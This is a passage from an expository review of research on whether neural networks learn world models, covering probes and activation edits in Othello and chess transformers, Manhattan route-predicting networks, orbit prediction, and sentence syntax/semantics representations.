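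Removing the matching centroid cut similarity substantially in both cases. Removing another sentence's semantic centroid reduced paraphrase similarity less. Removing a mismatched syntax centroid also had a smaller effect than removing the matching one, except in the middle layers, where the two effects were about equal with joined tokens. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes part of its information about syntax and meaning linearly. In the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of a sentence vector's squared length.

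Removing the semantic centroid left the similarity between syntax twins largely intact, and had about the same effect as removing an unrelated sentence's centroid. But removing the syntax centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and did so more than removing a randomly chosen syntax centroid. Acevedo and colleagues offer the intuitive explanation that a sentence's structure survives the loss of its meaning, but removing the syntax may also remove information that affects meaning, such as which noun comes before the verb. They note that the asymmetry fits the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous module.

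Their second test complicates this interpretation. They trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's template, and separately checked how often a sentence's correct paraphrase was among the three closest to it. The table gives each score at its best layer.

| What they removed | Template named correctly | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
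| The sentence's syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| An unrelated syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, so the asymmetry depends on how one measures meaning. It may also depend on the layer, because a table that reports only the best layers can omit damage in the others. The separation itself is better supported, because removing the semantic centroid hardly affects syntax on either measure, and removing the syntax centroid ruins the template probe but leaves paraphrases easy to find.

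All the sentences had at most ten words. Acevedo and colleagues also altered the vectors only after the model had computed them and never passed the altered vectors to later layers, so the experiment is not a causal intervention.

### Two kinds of target

"Semantics" in this experiment means what a sentence shares with its translations, which is different from a world state. All six translations of "she poured the red beaker into the green one" describe the same pouring, so their average should capture it. If the model also represented the red beaker as now empty for each translation, the average would contain that too, but there would be no way to separate it from the sentence's meaning in this experiment. A researcher could separate them by using sentences with different meanings that leave the red beaker in the same state, such as "she drank everything in the red beaker". The researcher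 would also need to put the same sentence in different stories, where it leads to different states.

The two kinds of target also need different labels. An annotator can draw a parse tree from the sentence alone, and the tree is the same whether the sentence is true or false. Even a Jabberwocky sentence has one. Annotators have parsed more than 16,000 sentences by hand for the English Web Treebank, which Diego-Simón and colleagues used, and automatic parsers can label as many more as a researcher wants.

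To test for a world state, researchers need a record of the situation that does not come from the text. In the scheme of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the list of empty beakers comes from looking at the laboratory, not from reading the story. Someone who labelled the beakers from the story alone would copy its errors and have to guess whatever it left out. Researchers therefore look for situations they can check independently, such as a simulation, a map, or a board game whose rules fix the position after every move.

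## Board positions in networks trained on game moves

A board game transcript lists moves, such as "C5, C6, C7", but not which squares hold which pieces. Researchers can work out the positions from the moves and the rules, then compare them with a network's activations. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) recommended chess for this reason. Its evidence came from the networks' predicted moves, so it did not show how their activations might store a board.

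### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello, a simpler game than chess. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the formal definition of a world model in the first section.) Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares that are not named in the transcript of the game, and one disc may change colour many times.

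Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The network began with random weights, and nothing in the input indicated which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

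On games outside the training set, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games as the explanation, a further version was trained on data without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02%.

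They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe (% errors) | Probe with a hidden layer (% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The probe's hidden layer made almost no difference on the untrained network, so training must have added information about the board that the probe alone could not supply. Linear probes could barely recover this information, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

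### Flipping a disc

To find out whether the network uses this board, they changed one disc in the activations and left the transcript alone. The start of a game is enough to show what such a change should do. Letters mark rows and numbers mark columns:

```
     Start           After C5        D5 edited
     3 4 5 6         3 4 5 6         3 4 5 6
B    . . . .         . . . .         . . . .
C    . . . .         . . B .         . . B .
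D    . B W .         . B B .         . B W .
E    . W B .         . W B .         . W B .
F    . . . .         . . . .         . . . .
```

Black's move to C5 turns the disc on D5 black, and white may then play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white, C6 would be illegal and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. No real game can reach that position, because playing C5 has to flip the disc on D5.

Li and colleagues made their edits by gradient descent. They calculated how each number in the activation affects the probe's output, and nudged the activation until the probe classified the square as they wanted:

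x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error against the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit at several successive layers.

If the edited board has N legal moves, those should be the network's N most probable moves. Li and colleagues counted every illegal move in the top N and every legal move missing from it as an error, so one misplaced move counts twice. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, which is about six misplaced moves per hundred positions. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A memorised link between move sequences and replies would not produce the right moves for a board that no sequence leads to.

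### "Mine" and "yours"

Board positions had appeared to be stored nonlinearly because the probes were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for linear probes trained on black and white.

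Four short openings show why the labels matter. Each row follows the disc on D5. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does.

| Moves so far | Disc on D5 | Next to move | Relative label | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | white | yours | −1 | −1 |
| C5, C4 | black | black | mine | 1 | 1 |
| C5, C6 | white | black | yours | −1 | 1 |
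| C5, C6, C7 | white | white | mine | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the activations store m and t. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + c and outputs "black" when the result is positive. The two black rows require −a − b + c > 0 and a + b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white rows require −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c classifies all four rows correctly.

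A probe for "mine" only has to read m, which records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. The piece's colour is the product of m and t, where t records whose turn it is. A probe with a hidden layer can compute that product, which explains why the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues succeeded. If the network had stored colour and turn instead, a linear probe would have worked for colour and failed for "mine".

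In hindsight, the relative code makes sense because it lets one set of rules cover both players. A move is legal if a line of "yours" leads from an empty square to a "mine", whoever is playing, while a network that worked with colours would need a separate version of every rule for each colour. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can miss a simple representation by projecting their preconceptions onto the network. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) supports this conclusion with a second game. It found that a transformer trained on Sudoku organises its linear representation by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, whereas the Othello work would suggest a cell-by-cell representation.

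The size of the improvement over a baseline is less certain than the 99.6% accuracy. For probes on an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy with linear probes, while Li and colleagues report about 73% with colour labels. A safer comparison is the 61.8% accuracy from always choosing the most common state for that square at that point in the game. Identifying whose disc is on a square is harder than telling whether the square is empty, because a square stops being empty once its name appears in the transcript. A probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention step.

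Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding a linear direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activation at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same result as the earlier gradient-descent edits. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors. These results meet the "causally used" grade more convincingly than the earlier edits, because adding a single direction is less likely than repeated optimisation to produce the right answer through side effects.

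### Chess positions and the skill of the players

The linear method had worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small, and trained transformers to predict the transcripts of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of the points against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data by the tenth turn.

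Karvonen trained separate linear probes for white's turns and black's turns, which avoids the colour problem. The probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of chess piece from either side, which makes 13 possible states. They classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this board, he picked a piece it was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. If the network then treated the square as empty, its moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

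| Larger network | Legal on the real board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

After the edit, the network's moves fit the imaginary board better than the real one, which would not happen if the edit had merely disrupted the network. Some of these moves put another piece on the "vacated" square, which is legal only if the original piece is gone. However, the edit also made other pawns less distinct in the activations, and Karvonen reports results from the best of several settings for the edit's strength and layers.

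Human games, unlike random ones, reflect the players' skill, because strong and weak players choose different moves. A linear probe on the trained network distinguished chess players with Elo ratings below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. The transcripts contain no ratings, so the network must infer skill from the moves.

Karvonen also computed a difference-of-means direction from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. In normal games, adding this direction to the network's activations raised its win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely reason is that random openings look like bad play, and a network trained to continue transcripts follows them with more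 bad moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as weak play.

### A bag of heuristics

The edits show that these networks use a representation of the board, but not how they compute it. A person would replay the game, flipping the discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer cannot do this for a whole Othello game, because each move would need its own layer. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

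The 2024 analysis *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposed that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeat that analysis's best-known example, a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when A4 was the last move and there are discs on B4 and C4. If D4 is empty, nothing closes the line, so the rule gives the wrong answer and other neurons have to outweigh it. The rule also applies only to this one stretch of the board.

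Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network works like this. For each neuron, they fitted a short decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no tests such as "is E2 mine?", to predict the neuron's activation from the board. The trees fit best in one of the two layers that mainly select legal moves, where they explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of the trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but when they deleted the neurons, its performance dropped sharply.

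They also tested individual rules. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first line. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the first line made the move legal, and in 0.76% of those where the second line did. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most positions the move kept much more of its probability, so the network has other mechanisms as well. Some of these are not local rules. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found circuits for carrying changes of ownership forward from one move to the next.

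These findings are compatible with a world model as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it. The definition restricts how the world model is read from the activations, but not how the network computes it, so a large set of clumsy rules would qualify if together they produced the correct board. People often treat the findings as a rival to the world-model account. Gupta and Pruthi, for example, contrast "clean, human-like mental models" with collections of learned heuristics, which conflates whether the network represents the board with how elegantly it computes it.

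Editing the stored board changes the network's predictions a great deal. It would change nothing if the heuristics led directly from the moves to the predictions without a board in between, which is what would make them an alternative to a world model. The rules that Singh and colleagues found are also consistent with a world model, since their conditions are facts about the board. For most of the game, then, the local rules seem to be how the network implements its world model.

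There is some evidence that the network uses shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the first layer at which the legal moves were correct. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. It still happened when they counted only the squares needed to make the legal moves legal. With few empty squares left, cruder rules may be enough, and training only on legal moves does little to make a network distinguish boards that allow the same ones. Sequence models do tend to group such boards together. Even so, editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of games reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both this representation and shortcuts.

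One commenter on the 2024 analysis thought a bag of heuristics might be close to the best this architecture can do. That is plausible, because a transformer without loops has to check every square separately whichever method it uses. The main drawback of learning separate rules for each part of the board is that the network may fail in positions that rarely came up in training, whereas a program with one general rule for flipping discs handles any position.

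### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess-playing networks against opponents that try to provoke illegal moves. They call a network *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every possible sequence of legal moves. They trained 24 transformers, using six sets of games and four training methods. In each test game, the opponent played white, made only legal moves, and won if the network replied with an illegal one.

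The table shows how often this happened to three networks trained to predict the next token in random games. The "hostile" opponent chose whichever move made some illegal reply most probable. In the last column, white played the moves that the network would choose for white.

| Training games | Hostile opponent (%) | Random opponent (%) | Network's own moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 41.9 |
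| 2 million | 99.9 | 85.4 | 40.8 |
| 10 million | 97.2 | 67.3 | 17.2 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The failure rates are per game, so they look worse than per-move rates would. A network that is right on 99.8% of its moves still has about an 8% chance of making at least one mistake in 40 moves. The network trained on 16 million Lichess games failed in 10.7% of games against a random opponent, which is not much more. The hostile opponent's near-certain success is harder to explain this way, because it means that almost any game can lead to a position where the network fails.

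In contrast, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports almost perfect legal-move accuracy on unfamiliar positions by the end of training. Both results can be right, because unusual positions test how often a network fails outside its training distribution, while a hostile opponent tests whether anyone can find a failure. The chess networks come closer to the fourth grade of evidence, reliable use in new conditions, on unusual positions than against a hostile opponent.

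Balogh and Jelasity also make a more direct challenge, concluding that in most of their networks the board that a probe recovers has no causal role in predicting the next token. They tested the networks against several opponents, one of which chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. A network that relied on that board should have made many illegal moves against this opponent, but every network trained on random games made fewer than it did against an opponent that moved at random.

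However, Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. Karvonen's accuracy for the board peaked at the sixth of eight layers in his smaller network, and the effect of his edits depended heavily on the layer. Editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing only the eighth made 42.5% legal, hardly better than the 41.0% with no edit. By the last layer of these networks, the move is mostly determined, and the board representation that remains there may no longer be used. Their result is good evidence against treating the board recovered by a last-layer probe as the one the network uses, but much weaker evidence against the earlier interventions.

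### More models and other games

Othello-GPT is one small network, so Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same games. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. After training on 2,000 games, their error rates were between 34% and 77%. When the models trained on the full set had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were 2.8% to 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary language helped little and often made the results worse, particularly with little data.

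Yuan and Søgaard also claim stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two then matched. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they take to mean that the models had learned the same features of the board. But two models' activations can match without either model representing the board correctly. The models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. The comparison shows that different architectures learn similar representations of Othello transcripts, but the evidence that these representations include the board still comes mostly from probes and edits.

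In poker, unlike the other games here, players cannot see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-style model on records of poker hands. They could recover a hand's rank and its equity (the share of the pot it would win on average) from the model's activations. This would be a representation of an uncertain situation instead of a known one. However, they used mainly nonlinear probes, and the Othello results show that findings can depend heavily on the type of probe. Their evidence is correlational, so its grade is "readable".

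*Chess-World-Model* (2026) provides a benchmark of 10 million games on which networks learn to output the exact board position from the moves. The benchmark is useful for comparing architectures, but success on it would not show that predicting moves leads a network to represent the board, because the networks are trained to output the board.

### What does not carry over to language

An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and researchers know this complete list before they train a probe. There is no complete list for a story, since a reader may need to know any or none of the characters' possessions, locations and beliefs.

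An Othello transcript determines the board completely, while a text leaves most of its situation unstated. But the games are harder than language in another respect, because a transcript never gives the colour of a disc. A story can state that a beaker is empty, and a network could then answer a question about the beaker correctly by copying the word.

The largest difference between Othello-GPT and a general language model may be in their training. Othello-GPT uses all 25 million of its parameters for one game, and because the moves in its training games are random, it can only learn to predict which moves are legal. A general language model divides its capacity among many subjects, and a rough idea of the situation is enough to predict the next word in most of its text. Even within Othello, the board state was harder to decode from the network trained on championship games than from the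 one trained on random games, although the smaller championship dataset may explain this. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the setting a little by training some networks on a mixture of Othello variants. Li and colleagues suggested going further by generating ordinary sentences from a simulated world, so that the text resembles natural language but researchers still know the true state.

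## Street maps: whether a network's map is coherent, and whether it is used

A street plan suits these experiments as well as a game board does, because it fixes where each turn leads. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and concluded that the map implied by the networks' directions was incoherent. In September 2026 another group found an accurate map encoded in the activations of one of those networks. Both findings can be true, since the first is about the networks' directions rather than their activations.

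### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, NE, E", followed by a marker for the end of the trip. It does not name the intersections along the way. They trained separate networks on three sets of routes:

- 2.9 million shortest paths
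- 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which imitate traffic by altering the lengths of the streets
- 91 million random walks

The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of pairs. Nearly 100% of the networks' top-ranked turns were legal, and linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. By the standards of the board-game studies, these results show that the networks had learned the map.

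Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two positions can also allow the same next move but differ in what they allow many moves later.

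### Two routes to the same corner

A better test looks at longer sequences of moves. Vafa and colleagues base theirs on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which covers systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a system, two routes that end in the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. For any two states that really differ, some continuation is possible from only one of them.

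A town with four intersections and three two-way streets shows how this works:

```
A --- B
      |
C --- D
```

| Intersection | Legal next moves | Legal sequences of two moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | E | EW, ES |
| B | W, S | WE, SN, SW |
| C | E | EW, EN |
| D | W, N | WE, NW, NS |

Suppose two taxis start at B. One drives west and then east, the other south and then north. Both end up back at B, so a network should accept the same continuations after "W, E" as after "S, N". If it accepts "S, W" after only one of these routes, it fails the *compression* test.

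The *distinction* test compares routes that end in different places. East is the only legal move at both A and C, so a network that treated them as the same place would still predict the next move correctly. The difference appears one move later, because a taxi can go east and then south from A but not from C.

The distinction test measures recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the true separating sequences that also separate the two places for the network. *Precision* is the share of the network's separating sequences that are correct. Counting only the shortest ones, the sequences of up to four moves that are possible from A but not from C are ES and EWES. Suppose a network accepts both after a route to A, but also wrongly accepts EWES after a route to C. Its recall is then 1/2. If it also accepts the impossible EE after the route to A but not after the route to C, its separating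 sequences are ES and EE, and its precision is 1/2.

In Manhattan, the state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the destination determines where the trip may end. A network "accepts" a sequence if it gives every move a probability above 1%. For each pair of routes in the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the pair failed if the network rejected any of them after the other. The table shows the results and the share of routes that were valid when forced detours replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

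| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The blocked streets in Quanta Magazine's account correspond to this detour test. The collapse affected only the two networks trained on shortest paths. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns, and 51% of the time when each detour was the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

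Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. They kept the intersections in their true positions and added a false street only when real streets could not account for a generated route. The random-walk network's map still had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional random errors could produce such a map, they took correct routes and randomly changed turns at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one.

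This comparison rules out random errors, but it does not show that the network's internal map is wrong. A network with a correct map would also make systematic mistakes if it sometimes lost track of its position, because it would choose turns that are legal somewhere else.

The two versions of Othello-GPT got very different results on the same tests. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When 1% of the championship version's moves were replaced with random ones, it completed only 66% of games legally. For both street maps and Othello, the networks trained on random sequences did better than those trained on purposeful ones. A likely reason is that random sequences visit many more states and reach each of them in more ways.

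Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4, long since superseded, solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often judged the same new clue differently after one set than after the other, so it scored only 0.21 on compression.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

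A network with a useful model of its domain should be able to apply it to new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this by *fine-tuning* networks (training them further) on very small datasets. Many rules fit any such dataset, so a network's predictions on new inputs show which rules it tends to adopt. The researchers call this tendency the network's *inductive bias*.

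In the four-intersection town, a researcher could label A and D with 1 and B and C with 0, then fine-tune the network on a few labelled routes. If the network generalises by intersection, it will give the same label to new routes that end in the same place. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings and computes two scores:

respects state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

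A network that predicts 1 for everything respects state perfectly but does not distinguish states at all. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

They tested five network designs on Othello, using 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Transformers trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 for respecting the board state and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. Transformers that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict legal moves brought no benefit on this test.

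The trained networks tended to group boards by their legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing two boards when they allowed the same moves and 0.625 when they did not. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

A simpler task gave more mixed results. The networks tracked an object on a line of five positions, which could move left, move right or stay put at each step. The outputs of all the trained networks were more consistent with the object's position than those of untrained networks. Among the trained networks, the transformer scored lowest, at 0.483, and the highest score was 0.782.

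### Orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits from their geometric shape, but Isaac Newton's laws extended to other problems, including finding the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws.

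In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on small datasets computed from this state. When the network extrapolated from these datasets, it made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions also differed between states that were very similar.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. The correct law is

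F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law on all five samples.

One could object that the network could not have known the masses, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance varied within an orbit. They also repeated the broader test with a network trained on pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results remained poor.

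They gave a smaller version of the force test to three leading language models of mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received an orbit with ten force values filled in and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the result mainly shows that the models did not infer Newton's law from the data, and it is not evidence about whether they have learned the law.

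Fine-tuning experiments measure what a network learns easily, which may differ from what its activations encode. For example, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three other tasks that depend on the board, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs. Pretraining on moves raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75.4% to 95.6%. The network had therefore learned something useful about the board, even though the test with small, randomly labelled datasets showed no benefit from pretraining.

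### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the Manhattan case. They argue that an illegal turn has at least two possible causes. The network may have a wrong map, or it may have a correct map and lose track of where the taxi is. The 2024 tests looked only at the network's output, so they could not distinguish the two causes. Beckmann and colleagues therefore studied the activations of the 48-layer random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT.

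They first computed a difference-of-means direction for every intersection. At layer 18, they could identify the taxi's current intersection by finding the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current activation. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was correct at least 90% of the time on new rides.

To find out whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi in the activations and left the text alone. In the four-intersection town, suppose the taxi is at B and its destination is D, so it should go south. The experimenter subtracts the direction for B and adds the direction for C:

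h′ = h − 1.5u(B) + 1.5u(C)

If the network uses this information, it should now choose east, which leads from C to D but is impossible from B. For 94.0% of intersections in Manhattan, the edit produced the predicted move in more than half of the test scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, the network chose that move 93.0% of the time after the edit, never without it, and 8.0% of the time when the edit used directions from random intersections instead.

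To test whether the network also represents streets, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing an intersection into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, that intersection was the correct next one out of 4,516 candidates. In a separate test, linear probes read ordinary activations at intersections left out of the probes' training, and correctly identified where a given move would lead in 89.2% of cases.

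The network tracks its position by updating earlier positions. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all the earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept that information for the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7%.

A separate signal indicates the direction of the destination. To find this *goal compass*, they divided rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination and looked for a plane in the activations where the group averages formed a circle. The angle of an activation in this plane gave the bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction with the same median error. When they removed the plane, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of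 moves were still legal. The network therefore uses partly separate mechanisms to represent the streets and to choose a route.

### How overlapping positions cause illegal turns

The activations have 1,600 dimensions, far fewer than the number of intersections, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. The intersections are packed more tightly than necessary, since 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among their directions.

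Overlap makes the network vulnerable to noise. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength w, and the direction of another intersection has a cosine similarity of c with the true one. The signal then also produces a reading of cw for the wrong intersection. The wrong reading overtakes the true one if noise raises it, relative to the true reading, by more than

w − cw = w(1 − c)

Intersections have an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with their nearest neighbours in the activations. The noise would have to exceed 165 with a signal of strength 500, but only about 83 with a signal of 250.

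The rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps weakened the signal in this way. The median trip was 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. The network also often took long detours because it had learned from random walks. Illegal moves were concentrated in positions where the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was at least 20 moves from its destination. These positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the longer rides, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

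Illegal moves occurred in 8.5% of the longer rides. Beckmann and colleagues sorted them into four main types and then removed the noise to see how much the probability of illegal moves would fall.

| Type of failure | Share of illegal moves | State of the activations | Fall in illegal probability without the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection has the strongest reading, and its direction partly overlaps with the true one | 80% |
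| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection has the strongest reading, but others are strong enough to promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The strongest reading belongs to an intersection whose direction has little overlap with the true one | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop appears far from the destination, with unusually strong noise | 74% |

Most slips do no harm because intersections that allow the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other's. In the four-intersection town, A and C would have similar directions. If the reading for C became the strongest while the taxi was at A, the network would still predict east, which is legal. At the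 next step it would have to recover the correct position, because going north, the natural continuation from C, would be impossible. The record of earlier positions makes this possible.

Vafa and colleagues found the same grouping in 2025 and took it as a sign that networks do not fully capture the true state. The Manhattan network shows that a network can group states by legal moves and still distinguish nearly all of them. The overlap may explain part of the 2025 result, because a network fine-tuned on a few examples from one intersection or board would tend to apply what it learned to others with similar directions.

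Grouping by legal moves also seems to come first in training. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through training. After 1,500 steps, it gave the exact set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections could be identified with at least 90% accuracy. By the end of training, 99.6% could be identified that accurately.

### What the repair does and does not fix

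Beckmann and colleagues explain the detour and compression failures in the same way. Individual forced turns did not noticeably weaken the position signal, but repeated ones kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, where the signal is weak.

In the compression test, they examined 146 pairs of routes. The correct shared intersection could be read from the activations at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the intersection was still readable at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. A result in the 2024 paper fits this explanation, since the same network scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move.

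As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the correct intersection to the activations after every move. The table shows the effect.

| Test of the random-walk network | Without the added position | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destination reached despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

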